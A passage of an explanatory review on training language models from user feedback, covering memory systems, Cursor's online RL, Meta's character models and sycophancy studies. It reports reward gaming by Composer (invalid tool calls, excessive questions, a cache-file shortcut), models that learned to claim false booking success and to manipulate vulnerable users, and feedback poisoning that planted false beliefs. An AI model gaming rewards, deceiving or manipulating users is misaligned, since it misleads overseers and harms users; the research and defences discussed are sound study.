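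The team compared three specialized memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with plain retrieval, which saves old conversations and looks up similar ones. None of the three consistently beat plain retrieval. On tasks with short requests and long answers, the model with no memory did better than every system with memory. Performance also fluctuated as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store a case.

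Ai and colleagues attribute the weak results to the memory systems being designed to recall facts from long conversations. The systems did beat simple keyword retrieval on a dataset that tests this kind of recall. But they store a comment such as "You left out the other side's argument" as another fact rather than as a lesson about how to do a task.

Li and colleagues later ran the benchmark with a different simulated user and got even weaker results for memory. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 out of 100 without any memory, about 49 with plain retrieval, and between 43.0 and 47.5 with four memory systems. Training on the same feedback did not reliably help either. Supervised fine-tuning on rewritten responses scored 48.6, and DPO scored 47.8. Their own method, which trains only on selected parts of the feedback, scored 55.9.

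These findings are compatible with the success of the household and shopping agents. Those agents' notes recorded one person's tastes, and the next task depended on those same tastes. Most of the feedback in MemoryBench concerns how well an answer served its purpose, which is closer to a general correction. Memory seems to work better for personal corrections than for general ones, although simulated users wrote the feedback in both cases.

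### Deciding what a follow-up message supports

SLIFT, as Li and colleagues call their method of selective self-learning, compares each point in a follow-up message with the user's original request. Suppose V(x) is the set of all fully valid answers to a request x, and V(x; c) contains those that also satisfy a point c. SLIFT gives the point one of three labels:

- **Fix**, if V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer must satisfy the point, as with the correct date of the Moon landing.
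- **Spec**, if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. The point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could ignore it.
- **Null**, if the point is unclear, irrelevant, in conflict with the request or a request for something new.

The model that assigns the labels is given only the request and the point, and is instructed not to treat a point as a requirement just because a user raised it later. In 15,000 records of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labeled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this strict test, only the points labeled Fix should change how the model being trained answers by default.

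A point's label determines which adapter it trains. Fix points change the model's default answers by training an adapter called the Generalist through self-distillation. Spec points train a separate adapter, the Specialist, which reads the request and the Generalist's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or writes a short instruction that the Generalist uses to revise it once. The Specialist should write an instruction only if the request or the draft makes a change relevant and the draft doesn't already include it. Null points train neither adapter.

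These conditions concern the request rather than the user. In one example, a user asks for an email requesting a manager's feedback on a dashboard. The Specialist recommends a shorter opening and two bullet points because a busy manager could scan them more easily. It would recommend the same to a user who hates bullet points. SLIFT therefore protects the shared model from personal corrections but does not personalize it. A deleted greeting would probably count as Spec, but the Specialist should still leave greetings in, because an ordinary request for an email doesn't show that the user dislikes them. A user who wants them removed still needs a personal memory or adapter.

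The label for the deleted medicine warning depends on whether the labeling model recognizes the danger. If it does, it can treat the warning as part of any valid note and label the deletion Null. Otherwise, it may mistake the deletion for a harmless preference for a shorter note.

The table shows results after training on the real conversations. The last column is for a version whose Specialist was trained without any examples in which the right decision was to leave the draft alone.

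| Model and test | Before training | SLIFT | Without "leave it alone" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 82.6 | 86.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 44.5 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B, IFEval | 65.9 | 69.7 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B, AlpacaEval 2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 64.1 |

SLIFT improved both models at following instructions and left their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, almost unchanged. When trained without the examples of restraint, both models followed instructions worse than they had before training, because the Specialist added refinements that broke requirements the draft had already met. After the full training, Ministral changed only 13% of the Generalist's drafts on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro.

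The labels are imperfect. Judgments by another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, matched 83% to 85% of the labels from real conversations. It classified 44 of 500 points labeled Fix as optional, so perhaps 9% of the material that changed the trained model's default answers was a matter of taste.

### When one user's feedback reaches everyone

SLIFT's labels also offer little protection against a user who lies about facts the model hasn't learned. A false claim about a recent event can look like any other factual correction. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who can only write prompts and rate the answers can insert false information into a model that later trains on user feedback.

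After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The same approach made the model write insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. The changes were in the weights, so they lasted and would affect people who had never seen the malicious feedback.

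The effect was much weaker when the model answered factual questions in its own words. In most of these experiments, it reverted to its earlier answers. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of these answers repeated the false claim. The effect was also smaller with DPO training. The main results come from one seven-billion-parameter model and a simulated log. The researchers could not examine the safeguards that commercial providers use.

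The same feedback would mislead only the person who gave it if it were stored in a personal memory or a per-user adapter, but in a group adapter it would also mislead that person's colleagues. A provider that trains a shared model needs other defenses. Hillel and colleagues did not test any, but their results help show which might work.

One defense is to limit how much each user can contribute. The limit has to be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because the effect depended mainly on how many malicious examples there were. About 100 of them still had a large effect when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones. A rule that no user may supply more than 1% of the data would have let nearly all of them through. If each user could contribute only five ratings on a topic, the attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100. Such a limit might reduce quality only slightly, since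 Peng and colleagues got a better reward model from many users than from the same amount of data from a few.

A provider can also wait until several unconnected users have made the same correction. The corrected date of the first Moon landing would soon pass, because many people know it. But the rule would hold back a specialist's correction of an obscure error that no one else had noticed, unless someone checked it against a reliable source. It would also let through the deletion of the medicine warning if many users found the warning tiresome, even though their agreement wouldn't show that the medicines are safe together.

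A test before release is the last chance to catch a planted belief, but a general test is likely to miss it. In the experiments, scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed while the model was learning false claims. A more sensitive test would ask both the old and new models about the subjects in the feedback. If an answer had changed, staff could check whether the new answer was true and how many users' feedback had led to it. The test should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, because a false belief may show up in only one of the two formats.

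## What happens when a model keeps learning from its users

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once, on a log collected beforehand. A provider can also train in a loop, by releasing a model, collecting users' reactions, training on them and releasing the updated model. *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that largely ignores its feedback leaves "performance on the table indefinitely". But errors can build up in a loop, because each version produces the responses the next one learns from.

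Cursor, which makes a code editor, repeatedly trains a model on reactions pooled from its users and reports steady gains. Kongsilp's small models learned every night from simulated users, and many ended up worse than they started.

### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they used the accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model.

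They wanted Tab to show nothing when it was likely to be wrong, since bad suggestions interrupt people's work. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had handled this with a separate small model. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot stayed silent if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, then

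expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an average reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an average reward of −0.15. Developers who wanted a threshold of 50% could use rewards of 0.5 for accepted suggestions and −0.5 for rejected ones. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

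Tab's training uses a policy gradient, which changes the weights in the direction

average of R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where s is the current state of the code, a is what Tab did, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in weights that would most increase the probability of doing it again. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, and a rejected one moves them the opposite way, a third as strongly. The average is correct only if the model in training produced the suggestions, so the data must be on-policy. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

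The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would show 79 in the same situations. Programmers would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70.

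### Releasing a coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can search a codebase, edit files and run commands. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the agent's main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated programmer is much harder to build. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a second kind of training that uses real sessions. As of March 2026, each cycle had five steps:

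1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for any significant loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the model in training or a very recent version of it. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy even with data this recent, and training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

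The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer than in those benchmarks. Cursor also scores code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves during a session. Because the tasks come from engineers at one company, the tests may miss a loss of ability in kinds of programming that those engineers seldom do.

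Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or another. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a user who complained after 100 of every 1,000 responses would now complain after about 97. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The two measures of user reactions are probably close to what the reward encourages, so they show that training achieved its immediate aim but are weaker evidence that the code improved in ways users didn't notice.

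A/B tests can also mislead when users change their requests in response to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two email assistants. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but for difficult emails the better assistant succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. The better assistant also writes excellent drafts more often, and an excellent draft encourages users to try something difficult next.

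In the second round, difficult emails therefore make up eight in nine requests to the better assistant but only one in nine to the weaker one. The better assistant now succeeds 72% of the time and the weaker one 83%, so a company that compared only success rates would release the weaker one. By Li's formula, the better assistant gains 4.4 points from writing better drafts but loses 15.6 from receiving harder requests.

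The same mechanism can raise a model's success rate without making it better at any task, if the model suggests easy follow-up tasks. Cursor's figures could be too high or too low, depending on whether programmers gave the new version easier or harder work. Separate results for each type of task would help show which. CursorBench avoids the problem by giving every version the same tasks, but it can't show how users will respond.

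### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, often called reward hacking, occurs when a model earns more reward without doing more of what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. When Composer attempted a hard task with valid calls and failed, it received a negative reward, which made such attempts less likely. Invalid calls brought no penalty, so Composer began to issue them on tasks where it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and giving them a negative reward.

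Cursor's Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward still didn't favor editing once the questions became excessive, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized, though they haven't published the new formula.

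Tab's reward is similar in that showing nothing always earns 0. That works for Tab because the programmer is already writing the code and loses little when no suggestion appears, whereas someone who has given Composer a task is still waiting for it to be done.

The needless questions could also have improved one of Cursor's measures of success, the proportion of Composer's edits that persist. If Composer edited only when it was almost sure to be right, that proportion would rise even though it did less work. A provider therefore has to track how much work a model does as well as how often users accept the result.

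Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward gaming easier to catch, because people who need working code will complain when a model cheats, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is true of failures that users can recognize, but each of Composer's questions might have seemed reasonable to the person who received it. The problem became clear only when staff looked at the editing rate across many users.

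Training in simulations has produced reward gaming too. During training for Composer 2, the model sometimes left long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. The model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function looked like. Cursor detected such shortcuts with AI monitoring tools.

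Cursor also gave Composer 2.5 more precise feedback on single mistakes. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one reward for the whole session does little to show which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and applies self-distillation to that turn only, much as Wang and colleagues did with hints for personal assistants.

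Data from Cursor's users now helps train models other than Composer. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* states that Grok 4.5, a general model trained with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. GitHub also trains on interaction data.

### When a reward model stops matching users

Meta used a slower training loop for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

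The exception was version 12, for which engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Meta's reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal test conversations. Training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement grew again in later versions.

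Meta also considered using users' reactions directly as the reward but decided against it. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often did to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favored long answers over questions, the opposite of the fault Composer's reward had produced. People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and goodbyes are common. Training on these reactions could therefore encourage the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Meta used predictions of the reactions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

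The Meta team found that training on fresh data increased engagement. It trained two models from the same weights, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older conversations. The first produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. Reward models also became outdated. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% of those from the following month.

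Frequent updates have also helped a simpler product. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning from clicks consistently raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. Clicks and engagement are plentiful and easy to measure, but they don't measure whether users were better off.

### Five judges for a model that learns overnight

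Kongsilp studied this kind of learning loop outside a company. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge decided had gone well, and it also reviewed lessons from recent days. Kongsilp did 127 runs, lasting from 14 days to a year.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The environment scores each purchase from 0 to 1, and Kongsilp counts a score below 0.5 as a failure. Separate tests on 50 tasks not used in training measured the model's progress on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the five judges after 14 days, with a model that never learned as a baseline.

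| Judge | Basis for its decision | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, with no misreadings | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| A separate feedback reader | The request and the user's reaction, but not the result | 40 |
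| No learning | None | 14 |

The feedback reader's score comes from a later experiment with the same kind of user. The true outcome is an ideal that a deployed assistant would rarely have.

Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then declined. After a week, they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but all of these runs had fallen by day 14. In a separate year-long experiment, five self-judging runs with feedback peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onward. Three alternative adapter designs, meant to protect what the model had already learned, didn't prevent the decline.

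Wrong lessons are a plausible cause, because failures made up 17% to 47% of what the self-judging models learned from. But when any judge except the true-outcome one rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and a successful retry produced a preference pair for DPO. Part of the gap may come from training on these extra pairs.

The skill the model learned was also simple: buying something within the 15-step limit. Before training, it usually searched until it reached the limit, and it bought something in only 19% of test tasks. After 14 days of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. More complex skills might deteriorate differently.

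### How polite thanks became wrong lessons

The separate feedback reader was another small model, trained beforehand to interpret users' reactions and then frozen so that the assistant's training could not change it. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader. The second was trained on a larger model's labels and was allowed to mistake at most 3% of negative reactions for approval in a calibration test.

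Kongsilp then made the simulated user more like a person, who might complain politely, reply vaguely or move on without comment. The user sometimes gave up and thanked the assistant for trying. In one case, the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the reader gave the user's warm goodbye the highest possible score. Three of the five runs with this reader trained on between one and three such failures on the first night. Those runs' scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

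Even a small error rate can do this because failures are common at the start. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 9 of its 30 tasks each day and fails at 21, and that its judge accepts 30% of the successes:

| | Judge accepts 3% of failures | Judge accepts 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Failures accepted | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| Share of lessons that are wrong | 19% | 61% |

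Even with a judge that rejects 97% of failures, about one lesson in five is wrong. The share of wrong lessons also changes with the assistant's ability, so the same judge can speed up either a decline or an improvement. If wrong lessons reduce the assistant's successes from 9 to 6, 73% of the next day's lessons will be wrong with the 20% judge. If good lessons raise its successes to 20, the share will be 25%.

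The third reader first checked whether a reaction clearly judged the result, and scored only those that did. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the earlier failures, and its labeling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers case.

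With the third reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that used the true outcome.

The decline may be due to too few lessons, but other runs with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

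A stricter judge doesn't necessarily reduce the share of wrong lessons either. In the invented example, a judge that accepts 10% of successes and 1% of failures also gets 19% of lessons wrong, but it provides only about one lesson a day instead of three. Strictness helps only if it cuts accepted failures by a larger percentage than accepted successes.

### When users cannot see the result

The simulated shopper always knew what the assistant had bought. But Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer can't see the database that the assistant is supposed to change. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all of their upcoming flights and thanked it at the end, although it had not completed the task. The third reader correctly interpreted the thanks as sincere. Across these runs, 80% of the lessons that reader accepted were failures.

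A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks before it began learning from customers' reactions and 4% after 30 days. The customers themselves were wrong about the outcome, so interpreting their reactions more accurately could not have prevented this decline. The provider would have needed to check the outcome in the database.

Correct lessons caused problems here too. When the same model learned only from verified successes, about three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it than retail tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. Learning from success may therefore narrow a model's abilities toward tasks it already does well. These averages come from only three runs, and Kongsilp didn't test a model without learning for comparison.

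Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. This relationship is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed can produce little except failures.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower had never learned anything.

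### What protects a loop

Cursor's loop differs from Kongsilp's in nearly every respect that might prevent a collapse.

| | Composer | Kongsilp's WebShop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | Many programmers | One simulated user |
| Data for each update | Billions of tokens | Lessons from 30 tasks, plus recent ones |
| What training changes | All the weights of a shared model | A small adapter |
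| Effect of a bad test result | Cursor can withhold the update | None; the next day starts with the new adapter |
| Response to a flawed reward | Staff change it | None during the run |

Pooling many users' reactions makes any single mistake unimportant. A failure that the user thanked the assistant for makes up a third of the night's new material if there are only three lessons, but it would hardly matter among a million interactions. However, pooling averages out only errors that differ from user to user. If most customers thank an assistant for failures they can't see, a million reactions will be as biased as thirty. Composer's broken tool calls came from a rule that applied to every user, so more data would not have removed the problem.

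Testing each update before accepting it would probably have prevented the sudden collapses in Kongsilp's experiments. The model took a test every morning, but the score was used only to measure performance. If the system had restored the previous day's adapter whenever the score dropped sharply, it could have retried the three runs that collapsed on the first night. An assistant on someone's phone could do the same with a small set of tasks whose answers are known. Testing whether it still matches the owner's taste would be harder, since only the owner can judge that.

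Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's reaction only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Kongsilp also proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a product. Cursor tracks later behavior by measuring whether an edit persists, which helps because a programmer may thank Composer for a change and still delete it when it fails.

Gradual decline is harder to detect than collapse. Suppose each release lowers a model's benchmark score by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the company makes four releases a day. Every release would pass a comparison with the one before it, yet after 30 days the score would have fallen 12 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the loss. Cursor hasn't published such a comparison for its five-hour releases, so its A/B results show that the loop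 can improve a model but not how long the improvement lasts.

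## When users approve of the wrong answer

Training can raise users' ratings and still leave them worse off, because people usually rate a response before they have experienced its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a simulated shopping assistant. A language model played a customer who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the details of the three products on offer. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

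The customer judged the assistant at the end of the conversation, before finding out whether the purchase was any good. As Llama 2 7B trained on these judgments, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the average value of their decisions fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

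A rating given right after a response measures how much users expect it to help, based on what they believe at that point. Training can raise the rating by making the response more useful or by making users too optimistic about it. When Composer gamed its reward, Cursor could rewrite the reward formula, but no formula can add information that users don't yet have when they give the rating.

### The GPT-4o update

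On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

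The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the main reward signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

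OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, which were now also part of the reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results are good.

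Users' ratings likely contributed to the sycophancy, but they haven't been proven to be the cause. The company hasn't published the weights it gave each reward or a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human feedback can turn biased comparisons into a more agreeable model. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement rises or falls depends on its covariance with the learned reward in the original model's responses. To a first approximation, agreement rises if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that don't.

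The formulas behind DPO show how large the increase can be. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a mistaken claim agree with the user, and that agreeing adds 0.2 to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the share that agree rises from 50% to 88%.

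The paper's remedy is to forbid any increase in agreement during training while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would have produced. This would presumably also limit agreement with users who are right, unless the developers can distinguish them from users who are wrong.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user approval could lead a model to do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on the reactions of simulated users in four settings.

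| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
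| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost never shown most of them. The team found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the others' suggested that they made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and behaved well with everyone else. It could do the same even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

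Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A model can then win everyone's approval only by treating the two groups differently, which gives it an incentive to do so. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A personal memory supplies that information, and Williams and colleagues expect separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse.

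The attempted remedies had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data replaced false claims of success with subtler attempts to put users off the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

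No real users took part in the experiments, and the team calls the rewards in the advice setting unrealistic. The results show what training can produce if some users give this kind of feedback, but they can't show how many users do.

### What real ratings reward

Some data on real users' approval comes from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The classifier found severe cases of the most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

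In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Conversations with signs that people had acted against their values, or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, received a lower share than average, and many of these people expressed regret. But conversations with signs that people had adopted false beliefs still received a higher share, presumably because these users didn't know the beliefs were false.

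The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Comparing two responses to the same request avoids this problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of such comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid.

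| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen response agreed more | Chosen response agreed less | Gap, in points | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

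People's preference for agreement was modest, and much of it was justified. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. These results count against the explanation that people who give feedback generally reward flattery.

The results are less reassuring for training on corrections, though. Chatbot Arena is the most like a correction log because people there judge responses to their own requests. It had by far the largest gap when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Modest gaps can also grow in training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response in 59% of HH-RLHF comparisons, a stronger preference than the 55% in the earlier calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where users were right, but they didn't train a model on the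 data to test this.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The same team picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained with such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

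### What a user profile does to agreement

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more personalization, but personalization can itself increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person to draw inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

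A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The person's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the message's phrasing suggested the person was closed to disagreement, and in 14% when it suggested the person was open to it. A memory that records "dislikes being corrected" might therefore be especially harmful, although the study didn't test this.

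Invented profiles may be more revealing than real ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

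| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when it received a user's history. Some of the other models did, but the personal details may not be the cause, since unrelated conversations also raised the rate of sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The prompt that contained the memory profile also told the model to personalize its response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile.

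Political explanations, however, came closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. In both studies the personal information was in the prompt, so neither measures what happens when a user's approval changes the weights.

### How a learned preference becomes entrenched

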